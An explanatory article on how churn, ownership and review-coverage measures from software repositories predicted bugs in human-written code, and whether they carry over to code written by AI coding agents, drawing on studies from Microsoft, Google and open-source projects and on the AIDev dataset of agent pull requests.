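# What repository-level signals reveal about the reliability of AI-authored code

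## Repositories, bug prediction and the three signals

A software repository holds a project's source code and the history of every change to it. For about two decades, researchers have used these histories to predict which parts of a program will fail, with measurements that don't require running or reading the code. Three of the most studied are churn (how much the code has changed), ownership (how much of the code its main author wrote) and review coverage (how much of the code someone checked before it was added). Researchers developed all three on code that people wrote. Coding agents, AI systems that edit a repository, run its tests and submit changes with little human input, now write much of the code that enters repositories. Researchers have not yet settled whether the three measurements still help predict which code will break.

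### What a repository records

Most projects keep their history with Git, a free version-control program, and many store it on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. The basic unit is the commit: a saved set of edits to one or more files, with an author, a time and a short message about its purpose. For any commit, Git can list the lines it added and the lines it deleted. An edited line shows up as one of each. Another command, `git blame`, goes through a file line by line and gives the last commit that touched each line. (The name is a little unfair, since most of those commits did nothing wrong.)

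Developers on a team usually work on a branch, a parallel copy of the code, rather than changing the main version directly. They then open a pull request (PR), which proposes a set of changes made up of one or more commits. Meta calls this a diff. In code review, colleagues read the changes, comment on particular lines, ask for corrections and eventually approve or reject them. Merging puts the changes into the main version. A project can protect its main branch so that GitHub blocks the merge until a reviewer has approved or the automatic tests have passed.

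An agent can go through the same steps. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which GitHub's Copilot agent received an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent replied and added a commit that addressed the comment. The resulting record has the same fields as any other, including an author, commits and a review.

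The usual explanation for why such records relate to bugs concerns the people who work on the code. If developers keep rewriting a file, its requirements may be unsettled or its design hard to get right, and each edit is another chance to make a mistake. Someone who has touched a file only once probably doesn't know what the rest of the program assumes about it. If only the author has read a change, nobody else has had the chance to spot any errors in it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, adds a point about accountability: the ordinary controls assume that the author and reviewer stay around, so that somebody can ask them later what they did and why.

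The signals are proxies for confusion, unfamiliarity and inattention, which Git does not record, and they can mislead. For example, a large, heavily used file will collect more edits and more bug reports than a small, obscure one, even if the edits did no harm.

### The three signals, computed on one file

Suppose a file is 1,000 lines long at the end of a six-month period. Over those months, three people made 40 commits to it: Ana 28, Ben 11 and Chi 1. Together they added 300 lines and deleted 150. A human other than the author reviewed 30 of the 40 commits before they were merged.

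**Churn** is the amount of code that developers add, change or delete over a period, here 450 lines. Relative churn divides that by the size of the code, which makes large and small files comparable:

relative churn = (lines added + lines deleted) / total lines = (300 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.45

The choice of denominator matters more than it might seem. This file had 850 lines when the period began, and dividing by that figure would give 0.53. The total also hides how the changes fell. The team may have edited many parts of the file once each, or rewritten the same few dozen lines over and over. A narrower measure, two-week churn, is aimed at the second pattern:

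two-week churn = new or changed lines that someone changes again or reverts within about two weeks / all new or changed lines

If the team reworked 24 of the 300 added lines within a fortnight of writing them, two-week churn would be 8%.

**Ownership** is the largest contributor's share of the commits to a component:

ownership = commits by the largest contributor / all commits = 28 / 40 = 70%

A minor contributor is someone who made less than 5% of the commits. This file has one, Chi, at 2.5%; Ben made 27.5%. With so few commits, a single one can change the count. If Chi had made two of the 40, her share would be exactly 5% and the file would have no minor contributors. The formula also ignores the size of a commit. Chi's single commit might have added 200 of the 300 new lines, and ownership would still be 70%. A "component" can be a file, as here, or a module or compiled program, and the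 same team's ownership can look concentrated at one level and scattered at another.

**Review coverage** is the share of changes that got a review before merging:

review coverage = reviewed changes / all merged changes = 30 / 40 = 75%

This example treats each commit as one change, but on GitHub the pull request is often the more natural unit because reviews attach to it. Review coverage means little unless we know who the reviewers were. It is 75% here because a second human read 30 of the 40 commits. If an automatic review tool had been the only reader of ten of those 30, coverage by any reviewer would still be 75%, but coverage by a human other than the author would fall to 50%. Authors who approve their own changes could also raise coverage by any reviewer.

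### What counts as failure

A signal can only predict something if there is an outcome to predict, and studies differ a good deal in what they choose. Five outcomes are common:

- **Modification.** Somebody later changes or deletes a line. Git records this for every line of every project, so it is cheap to measure at scale. The time a merged line stays unmodified is its survival.
- **Bug fix.** A later commit repairs a defect. Researchers usually recognise such commits by their messages or by a link to a bug report. Repairs of this kind are corrective maintenance, as opposed to adding features or adapting the code to new surroundings.
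- **Revert.** A commit undoes an earlier one. This often means trouble, though teams also revert sound changes that they merged too early.
- **Static-analysis warning.** A checking program inspects the code without running it and flags a suspicious pattern. Many of these patterns never cause a problem that a user would notice.
- **Production incident.** The released software misbehaves for real users and the company logs the event. This is closest to what most people mean by failure. Incidents are also comparatively rare, and the records are mostly private.

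The first of these signals can differ widely from the last. Suppose Ana writes a line that prints prices in euros, and six weeks later Ben changes the line because the shop has opened in Poland, where prices are in złoty. The line worked correctly the whole time, but a study of modification would count it as one that didn't last. A faulty line can also survive for years in a file that nobody opens. Long survival may therefore mean that the code is good, or that nobody has looked at it.

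Using modification as the outcome creates another problem when churn is the predictor, because the two are nearly the same measurement taken at different times. Finding that frequently changed code keeps changing is a much weaker result than finding that it later causes incidents.

### Tracing a bug back to a commit

To test whether a signal predicts bugs, researchers need to know which past commits introduced bugs. Nobody records this at the time, so researchers reconstruct it later, most often with SZZ, an algorithm named after the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) describes its premise that the commit that causes a bug adds lines that the later fix removes.

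Here is a history of three commits to an online shop that ships orders of 50 euros or more for free.

- Commit 1, January. Ana writes `if total >= 50: shipping = 0`.
- Commit 2, March. Ben tidies the file and turns the line into `if total > 50: shipping = 0`, losing the equals sign.
- In April a customer pays for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, and someone files bug report 212.
- Commit 3, May. Chi restores the equals sign. Her message reads "Fix #212: free shipping at exactly 50".

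SZZ then works backwards:

1. *Find the fix.* The original version looks through commit messages for a bug number or a keyword such as "fix", as *PR-SZZ* (2022) describes. Chi's message has both.
2. *List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.* There is one, the line with Ben's `>`.
3. *Ask who touched that line last.* Running `git blame` on the file as it stood just before Chi's commit returns commit 2.
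4. *Discard impossible candidates.* A common rule drops any commit made after the bug report, since it can't have caused a bug that someone had already seen. Ben's commit came a month before the report, so it stays.

The output labels commit 2 as having introduced a bug. Ana wrote the original line but isn't blamed, because `git blame` stops at the most recent change. That is correct in this history, but it would be wrong if Ben had only re-indented a line that Ana got wrong. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) also points out that a fix that only adds lines leaves nothing to trace. Work on the problem continues, and *SZZBench*, a new benchmark for diagnosing SZZ programs, appeared in November 2026.

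Just-in-time defect prediction uses these labels to estimate, when a developer submits a change, how likely it is to introduce a bug. Researchers take thousands of old commits, use SZZ to identify the ones that introduced bugs, and train a model to distinguish them from the rest using facts available at submission, such as the size of the change. The model therefore also learns from SZZ's mistakes. *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) pairs an open implementation of the algorithm with a study of this kind of prediction on Jenkins, a widely used automation server.

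### Three statistics

**AUC** is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, such as a bug-introducing commit above a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ordering, so when bugs are rare, a model with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms.

An **odds ratio** is one group's odds divided by another's, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of one group's pull requests introduce a bug and 10% of the other's do, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. This is slightly higher than the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 2.

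A **hazard ratio** (HR) compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups. If agent lines had an HR of 0.8 for modification relative to human lines, developers would be changing the agent lines still untouched at a given moment at 80% of the rate for untouched human lines. An HR above 1 would mean that agent lines get changed sooner. The standard model assumes that the ratio stays constant as the code ages, which may not be true.

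### How much code agents write

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools to complete a goal. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running the tests. The surrounding program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. Some agents then commit the work or open a pull request. Agents often leave traces, such as a bot account, a co-author line in the commit message, a typical branch name or a configuration file. Users can switch many of these off, so counts that depend on them can miss agent work.

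The broadest current figures come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on its own platform. Agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That is 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in a month, about six times the March number. The totals generally include private repositories. They measure only activity, and an agent-drafted request may have been heavily rewritten or never merged.

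AI World (2026) followed a million repositories of critical open-source software and found an agent as visible co-author on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. These shares are lower than GitHub's 40% partly because the dates differ and use jumped over the summer. Different populations and agents that left no visible mark probably also contribute to the gap. Robbes and colleagues counted projects instead of pull requests, and estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

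The numbers are much higher inside the big AI companies. Google's chief executive said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By October the figure was 90%, according to the French trade site LeMagIT's report on Anthropic's stock-market filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). These percentages are not directly comparable, because shares of lines, pull requests and projects can all move differently, and "AI-generated" may include autocompletion that a person accepted line by line.

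### AIDev

AIDev, a dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub, is the most important public source so far for research on agent code. The first release, described by Li, Zhang and Hassan in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held 456,535 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They identified these pull requests with simple searches, such as for branch names beginning with "codex/" for Codex, the bot account for Devin, and the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" for Claude Code.

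The current release runs to 1 August 2025 and has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Most in-depth studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). For these, Li and colleagues also supply the review comments, line-by-line changes and timeline of events, which researchers need to compute churn and review coverage. Researchers also need human work for comparison. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), for instance, compares the 33,596 with 6,618 human pull requests from the first half of 2025.

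The mix of agents in AIDev affects nearly everything built on the dataset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 Codex pull requests in the smaller set, or 65%, and only 459 from Claude Code. An average over "agents" in AIDev is therefore largely an average over Codex in its first few months.

The other is age, since every pull request in AIDev predates August 2025 and the models behind coding agents have improved a great deal since then. GitHub's count for September 2026 alone is more than a hundred times the size of the full dataset. Researchers keep using AIDev because collecting this much detail again is laborious. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) still draws its 465 pull requests from the smaller set, the only part that includes the changes themselves.

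## How churn and change history predicted bugs in human-written code

The best-known evidence that churn predicts bugs comes from Windows. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a later bundle of updates. The 44.97 million lines of code compiled into 2,465 binaries (programs and libraries). Microsoft recorded defects for each binary, so they measured churn for each binary too and tried to use it to predict the binary's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines.

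They first ran a regression on plain totals, such as the number of lines added or changed, lines deleted and edits made. Its R², the share of the variation in defect density that it explained, was 0.052, or about 5%. Replacing the totals with eight ratios raised R² to 0.811. The table gives each ratio's rank correlation with defect density, where 1 would mean that the binaries rank in the same order on both measures.

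| Ratio | Correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Lines added or changed / total lines | 0.88 |
| Files changed / all files | 0.87 |
| Lines deleted / total lines | 0.80 |
| Weeks of editing / all files | 0.73 |
| Lines worked on / weeks of editing | 0.37 |
| Number of edits / files changed | 0.29 |
| Lines added or changed / lines deleted | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on / number of edits | 0.26 |

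The result also held on binaries outside the training data. Nagappan and Ball fitted the model to 1,645 binaries and used it to predict defect densities for the other 820. The predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.93. A related model correctly classified about 89% of binaries as fault-prone or not.

Relative churn does better here because it accounts for the size of the binary. Suppose developers change 5,000 lines in each of two binaries, one with 10,000 lines and one with a million. Absolute churn is the same for both, but the change affects 50% of the small binary and 0.5% of the large one, so we would expect quite different numbers of defects per thousand lines.

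The most successful ratios also correlate with defect density partly because both are divided by the size of the binary. Two ratios with a common denominator can correlate even if their numerators are unrelated. If every binary had 10 defects and 500 changed lines, whatever its size, a binary of 10,000 lines would have 5% churn and 1 defect per thousand lines, and a binary of 100,000 lines would have 0.5% churn and 0.1 defects per thousand. The correlation would be perfect, even though the number of changed lines would be unrelated to the number of defects. In the table, the four ratios that divide by total lines or by all files have correlations of at least 0.73, and none of the other four is above 0.37. The jump from 5% to 81% therefore probably overstates how much of the prediction comes from churn, though the share of a binary that developers have rewritten may well matter a great deal.

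*Explaining Failures Using Software Dependences and Churn Metrics* (2006), a follow-up by Nagappan and Ball, looked at failures after release in the same operating system. Churn again predicted these failures well, and so did dependencies, the links between parts of a program that rely on each other.

### Predicting bugs from a single change

A warning about a whole binary, or even a file, leaves developers with a lot of code to search. Just-in-time prediction instead flags a single change, which its author still remembers. The standard study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013), covers more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects and describes each change with 14 measures in five groups.

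| Group | Measures | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems, directories and files touched; entropy | A scattered change is harder to keep track of |
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files beforehand | More new code gives more room for mistakes |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Code that had bugs before tends to have more |
| History | Earlier developers of the files; time since their last change; number of distinct last changes | Busy files take more effort to understand |
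| Experience | The author's earlier changes: all of them, weighted towards recent ones, and in the same subsystem | Newcomers may know the code less well |

Entropy measures how evenly a change is spread over the files it touches. If a developer modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, the entropy is 1.46, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three files. A change of 58 lines in one file and one line in each of the other two would score much lower.

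Kamei and colleagues mostly used SZZ to find the changes that had introduced bugs, but for one commercial project, a telephone switching system, experts had already traced the failures by hand. The team fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns measurements into a probability, and flagged every change with a predicted probability above 0.5.

On average, the models flagged 64% of the bug-introducing changes (recall), and 34% of the changes they flagged had in fact introduced a bug (precision). Overall accuracy was only 68%. In the open-source projects, about a fifth of changes introduced bugs, so labeling every change clean would have been about 80% accurate but caught no bugs.

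The daily workload gives a better idea of how useful the models might be. An average open-source project in the study had 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a bug. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, about 1.3 correctly and 2.1 incorrectly, and would miss roughly 0.6 that introduced a bug. Two unnecessary checks a day seems tolerable for a project of that size, but the same error rates would produce a long queue for a team whose agents open hundreds of pull requests a day.

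Some measures predicted higher risk in some projects and lower risk in others. Changes to recently edited files were riskier in all six open-source projects but safer in two commercial ones. Changes by more experienced authors were safer in three projects and riskier in three others, possibly because teams give the hardest work to their most experienced people. Changes to files that more developers had previously worked on were riskier in three commercial projects and safer in two open-source ones. This inconsistency also matters for Bird and colleagues' work on ownership.

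### Separating churn from size

Large files collect both more edits and more bug reports, so churn could predict bugs simply because it is a rough measure of size. *Co-Change Graph Entropy* (Hrishikesh and Bhardwaj, 2025) calculated a score for each file in eight Apache projects from its share of all the changes before a release, then compared the score with the number of defects in the file afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.78. Neither the score nor the defect count accounts for file length, so we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from size.

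SZZ may make this worse by attributing more bugs to large commits, since a later bug fix is more likely to touch a line from a commit that wrote 500 lines than from one that wrote five. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2020) built prediction models for successive three-month periods of OpenStack, a large open-source system for running data centres. The size of a change supplied between 20% and 49% of a model's explanatory power, depending on the period, and was the most important group of measures in eight of the nine periods.

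One reply to the objection is to use bug density, the number of bugs per line. Besides the problem of common denominators, density is a fair comparison only if bugs increase in proportion to length. If one file is twice as long as another but has only one and a half times as many bugs, density will make the shorter file look worse.

Kamei and colleagues replied differently, by comparing predictions on how many bug-introducing changes a reviewer would find with a limited amount of work. I find this reply more persuasive for practical purposes.

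A reviewer with time to read 20% of the modified lines would find about 20% of the bug-introducing changes by reading changes in random order. Reading them in order of predicted risk found only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, because the model put the largest changes first and these used up the time.

They then trained a model to predict risk *per modified line*. Suppose a reviewer has time for 200 lines. Reading one 200-line change with a 60% chance of containing a bug would find 0.6 buggy changes on average. Reading ten 20-line changes with a 15% chance each would find 1.5, so the reviewer should read the small ones first. With changes ranked this way, 20% of the effort found 28% of the bug-introducing changes in open source and 43% in the commercial projects, or 35% overall. Risk can therefore still be partly predicted after accounting for size, though the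 gain over random order was modest in the open-source projects, and Mozilla showed none. The calculation also treats ten small reviews as no more work than one large one, even though a reviewer has to work out the context each time.

### Change history against measures of the code

Researchers can also predict bugs from the code itself, using its length, the number of branches in its logic or how many other parts it calls. They usually call these measures product metrics, and they call measures of change history process metrics. Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006), in *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, found that complexity correlated with failures after release in five Microsoft systems, but no single set of complexity measures worked best in all of them. Menzies (2025), in *Retrospective*, similarly recalls that in his 2007 study of seven data sets, only two or three of about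 three dozen code measures were worth keeping in each data set, and they were different ones each time.

Rahman and Devanbu (2013), in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better*, compared process and product metrics across 85 releases of 12 large open-source projects. Process metrics generally predicted bugs better. One explanation is what they call stasis: product metrics change little between releases, so a model that relies on them keeps flagging the same files, including complicated ones that developers debugged years ago. Process metrics change as developers work on the code. If two files are equally complicated, but one has been untouched for three years and a newcomer rewrote the other last week, only their change history distinguishes them.

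*Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2022) repeated the comparison on hundreds of projects and found a wider gap. The best models using process metrics had a median AUC of 0.95, against 0.54 for product metrics, which is hardly better than guessing. The paper also reports that the apparent importance of individual metrics differs greatly between small and large samples of projects.

Change history is still competitive with other predictors in recent work. *Will It Break in Production?* (De Rosa and Liguori, 2026) examined the narrower question of whether a given bug in a Python program will escape testing and reach users. Across more than 4,000 bugs and 83 metrics, code age, churn and developer activity were among the best predictors, together with class and file size. The best models caught 85% to 90% of the bugs that escaped (their recall), but their F1, which combines recall and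 precision, was 0.71 to 0.73. This is less impressive than the recall suggests, since on balanced data, predicting that every bug escapes would give an F1 of 0.67.

The language models in the same study did worse on average, with F1 between 0.43 and 0.72 for proprietary systems and below 0.4 for open ones that De Rosa and Liguori trained further. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *ReDef*. They trained four code models to recognise faulty changes and then distorted the input, for example by swapping the added and deleted code. Performance stayed almost the same, so the models were probably relying on superficial cues. The four included CodeBERT and Qwen2.5, which are far behind current systems, so the result may not apply to a newer model that can run the code and investigate.

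### How prediction models go out of date

A just-in-time model assumes that next year's bug-introducing changes will resemble last year's. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, tested this on 37,524 changes from OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. They divided each history into periods of three or six months, trained models on earlier periods and tested them on later ones. A year after training, the models were considerably worse at ranking changes and at estimating probabilities. The importance of size, experience and the other groups also rose and fell between periods. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on data from the last three months. (The 2013 study by Kamei and colleagues used a test that ignores dates, so its models could learn from changes made after the ones they were predicting.)

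Some of the decay might come from bad labels. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues checked the 1,880 OpenStack bug reports by hand. Of these, 11% described problems with an outside cause, such as a change in someone else's software, and 29% did not describe bugs. With the outside causes removed, models trained on a single period still lost 8 to 19 AUC points after a year, compared with 3 to 34 in the original study.

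Those losses are measured from a model's score on its own training period, which tends to be inflated. The loss looks smaller when old and new models are compared on the same later changes. In each of the last three quarters, a year-old model scored only about two points lower than one trained on the previous quarter (0.72 versus 0.74 in the final quarter). In two earlier quarters, the gaps were six and eleven points.

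In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?* (2021), Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues reproduced the decay on the original data but found none in four other projects: Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment. Switching between two types of model made no difference. They point out that these four projects were not evolving rapidly, unlike Qt and OpenStack. Age alone may therefore cause little decay, which may depend instead on how much the project has changed since the model was trained.

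If so, a team that hands most of its coding to an agent within a few months should expect a bug-prediction model trained on its earlier work to become less accurate. This is an inference, since all of these studies predate coding agents. An agent may make larger changes, or spread them over more files, than the people whose work the model learned from. The same measurement may also mean something different for an agent. For example, if experience is measured by number of commits, a new bot account starts with none and can overtake every human on the team within weeks.

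The model's probability estimates would probably become inaccurate before its ranking of changes did. Suppose every kind of agent change were twice as likely to contain a bug as the equivalent human change. The model's estimates would be far too low, but it could still rank the agent's changes correctly by risk. If agents fail on different kinds of change from humans, the ranking would be wrong as well.

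Retraining would help, but it needs changes whose bugs have already been found. Some bugs take months to appear, and by then the team may be using a newer agent. The team could use data from projects that adopted agents earlier. Kamei, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) found that models trained on other projects tend to work best when researchers select the training data carefully.

### The field trial at Google

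Even a good prediction is useful only if developers act on it. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis et al., 2013) describes a trial at Google in which the code-review tool showed warnings on files with a history of bug fixes, giving recent fixes more weight. The trial found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. One difficulty was that the warnings gave developers no obvious action to take, because a file's past bugs don't show what is wrong with the current change and can't be removed from the file's history.

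Interest in such tools has nevertheless been high. Menzies cites a 2018 survey of 395 practitioners in which more than 90% were willing to adopt defect prediction. He also describes a telecommunications company whose model predicted 87% of code defects and cut inspection effort by 72%. What people say in a survey is weaker evidence than what they do in a trial, but the telecommunications case suggests that predictions can help when a company uses them to decide what to inspect. Meta and Amazon later put into production risk scores that are also tied to decisions about particular changes.

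## How ownership and review coverage predicted bugs in human-written code

Ownership is easier to act on than the warnings in Google's trial, since a company can decide who may change a file. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), gave this as a reason to study it. Managers should enforce ownership if it has a large effect on quality, but if the effect is small, they can avoid the bottleneck of putting one person in charge of each component.

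### Minor contributors in Windows

Bird and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7, which more than 2,000 developers worked on. For each binary, the unit Nagappan and Ball also used, they counted each developer's commits and the failures before release and in the six months afterwards. They excluded failures that the Windows team didn't think important enough to fix. One library, abocomp.dll, had 918 commits from 17 engineers, with an ownership of 41% and twelve minor contributors.

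They expected binaries with a dominant owner to fail less and binaries with many minor contributors to fail more, because someone who has made few of a component's commits probably knows it less well.

In Vista, the number of minor contributors had a rank correlation of 0.86 with failures before release and 0.70 with failures after it, compared with 0.72 and 0.69 for churn. Higher ownership went with fewer failures, as expected, but the correlation was weaker (−0.49 both before and after release). In Windows 7, the correlation for minor contributors was 0.93 before release but only 0.25 afterwards, when complexity had a stronger correlation (0.37) and ownership had almost none (−0.02). Many Windows 7 binaries had no reported post-release failures at the time of the analysis, so there was little to predict.

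The paper compares two anonymous binaries that show why correlations aren't enough. A.dll had eight contributors, four of them minor. B.dll had 78, 74 of them minor, and it had eight times as many failures before release and twice as many afterwards. But B.dll was larger and had changed far more, so its size or churn might explain the difference. Bird and colleagues therefore started with a regression on size, churn and complexity, then added the measures of who did the work. The table gives the share of the variation in failures that each model explained.

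| Measures in the model | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, churn and complexity | 26% | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| The same, plus all contributors | 40% | 35% | 68% | 21% |
| The same, plus minor contributors | 46% | 41% | 70% | 21% |
| The same, plus minor and major contributors and ownership | 50% | 44% | 72% | 22% |

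(The text of the paper puts the starting figure for Windows 7 after release at 28%, but the gains in its table only fit 18%.)

The number of minor contributors therefore predicts failures even after accounting for size, churn and complexity. The total number of contributors provides much of the same predictive power, though. In Vista before release, the total adds 14 percentage points and the number of minor contributors adds 20. In Windows 7, they add 44 and 46.

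The gains are also much larger before release than after it. Some of this difference may be due to reverse causation. If a binary has many bugs during development, people from other teams will help fix them, and each may become a minor contributor. This is mostly not a problem for failures after release, since they come later than the commits. For those failures, minor contributors add 12 points in Vista and 3 in Windows 7. Bird and colleagues suggest instead that Microsoft may already have been testing the risky binaries more heavily before shipping them.

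A minor contributor to one component is often an expert on another. Bird and colleagues had noticed, at Microsoft and in open-source projects such as Python, that the owner of one component often has to edit another that it depends on. For example, a developer repairing media playback in a web browser may need to change the media library, which someone else owns.

### Replications at Microsoft and in open source

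A binary can contain hundreds of files, so its ownership may look scattered even if every file has a single owner, and teams wouldn't split up a Windows library just to improve its ownership score. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) therefore measured ownership by file and directory in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They also raised the cutoff below which a contributor counts as minor from 5% to 50% of commits, because most files had only one or two contributors per release, and a single commit to a file with ten commits is already 10% of the total.

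Files with higher ownership had fewer bug fixes in every product, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.48. Correlations between a directory's bug fixes and the average ownership of its files ranged from −0.46 to −0.68. Files in which nobody had made half the commits had about six times as many bugs as the others. A model that used only ownership measures, including some based on the management hierarchy, found a median of 60% of the faulty directories, and 76% of the directories it flagged were faulty.

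Greiler and colleagues also left bug-fixing commits out of the ownership measures, and putting them back made little difference. This makes it less likely that people arriving to fix bugs explain the whole correlation. Their evidence on churn is weaker. A model that used only the number of edits did far worse than the ownership model, but its precision was exactly 0.19 in every product, for both files and directories, which is odd enough to make the comparison hard to trust. Neither model included lines of code, so the study extends the correlation to more products without settling how much ownership improves predictions based on size.

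Results differed in open-source projects. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) found no reliable relationship between ownership and bugs in seven Java projects. Greiler and colleagues objected that this study had kept the 5% threshold for single files, where it makes little sense. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues tested the relationship again in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (2015), using seven projects, including Rails, jQuery and Jenkins, written in six programming languages. They divided each project into modules and identified bug fixes by reading the commits made after a release, because they considered automatic methods too inaccurate.

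This time, modules with more minor contributors did have more bug fixes after release in all seven projects (correlations of 0.56 to 0.80), and modules with higher ownership had significantly fewer in five. But lines of code correlated with bug fixes about as strongly (0.50 to 0.80). Foucault and colleagues then put the measures into one regression to measure how much each contributed. They left out the count of minor contributors because its correlation with the number of developers was between 0.90 and 0.996. When measures overlap, the first one entered appears to contribute most, so they averaged each measure's contribution over every possible order. In each project, the largest contribution came from lines of code, the number of edits or the number of developers. Ownership contributed a negligible amount in five of the seven.

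### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from who works on these projects. In Windows, most developers were major contributors to at least one binary, while in the open-source projects, between 50% and 79% of developers were only ever minor contributors. A typical open-source module has a few core developers and many people who each fixed one thing. The number of minor contributors is also tied to the total number of contributors, because at most 20 people can each have 5% of the commits. A module with 100 contributors must therefore have at least 80 minor ones.

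The two studies also made different comparisons. Bird and colleagues compared minor contributors with size, churn and complexity, whereas Foucault and colleagues also included the number of developers in their model. The number of developers captures at least half of the gain in Windows too, so the studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. In both settings, code that more people have worked on has more bugs. Foucault and colleagues dispute whether dividing those people into major and minor contributors helps to predict bugs.

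The organisations probably also work differently. Microsoft's policies favoured strong ownership when it built Vista, so a binary with many commits from outsiders was an exception and may have been a sign of trouble. Jenkins's guidelines recommend shared ownership, so the same pattern is normal there. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had already compared Vista with Eclipse and Firefox. Ownership was related to failures in all three, but the strength of the relationship varied with how the projects were developed.

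Greiler and colleagues' interviews with six members of the Office team are consistent with this. Office discouraged strong ownership, but an expert on each area still approved changes to it. The engineers worried about files that different groups had been changing unexpectedly, but not about files they knew several people shared, though either kind could have an ownership of 30%.

The open-source result is limited by its small samples. The projects had between 16 and 184 modules each, compared with thousands of binaries in Windows. For PHPUnit, a testing tool, the regression used six measures to explain the bugs in 16 modules. It accounted for 94% of the variation, probably because of overfitting. Foucault and colleagues give good reason to doubt that ownership adds much in open source, but they could easily have missed a small effect.

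Results may also depend on how researchers define ownership. Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, found 79 relevant papers from 2005 to 2022 and drew up a taxonomy to organise them. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in *Code Ownership*, examine the two most common approaches, which measure each developer's share of the commits or of the lines. Measuring ownership line by line can even reverse the result. Foucault and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rahman and Devanbu in which the lines involved in bugs were more often the work of one developer.

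### Review coverage and participation

If minor contributors make more mistakes, the obvious remedy is to have someone who knows the code review their changes. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested whether review is associated with fewer bugs. They studied two releases of Qt and one each of two open-source toolkits, VTK for 3D graphics and ITK for medical image analysis. All three projects used Gerrit, a review tool that links each change to its review. The team measured coverage separately from participation, which is how much attention reviewers gave. For each component, defined as a directory, they counted the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after release.

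The paper's raw counts allow a simple comparison between components with complete coverage and the rest. The last column shows whether coverage still mattered in a regression that also included size, complexity, churn, earlier bugs and Bird and colleagues' ownership measures.

| Release | Changes with a review | Faulty components, complete coverage | Faulty components, incomplete coverage | Coverage significant in the regression |
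|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 98% | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) | Yes |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 96% | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) | No |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 39% | 13% (1 of 8) | 9% (14 of 162) | Yes |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 98% | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) | No |

Review coverage was significant in two of the four releases, but these were not the releases where the simple comparison favoured it most. In Qt 5.1.0, components with incomplete coverage were three times as likely to be faulty as those with complete coverage, but the other measures accounted for the difference. In ITK, components with complete coverage did worse, though only 24 components had any bugs.

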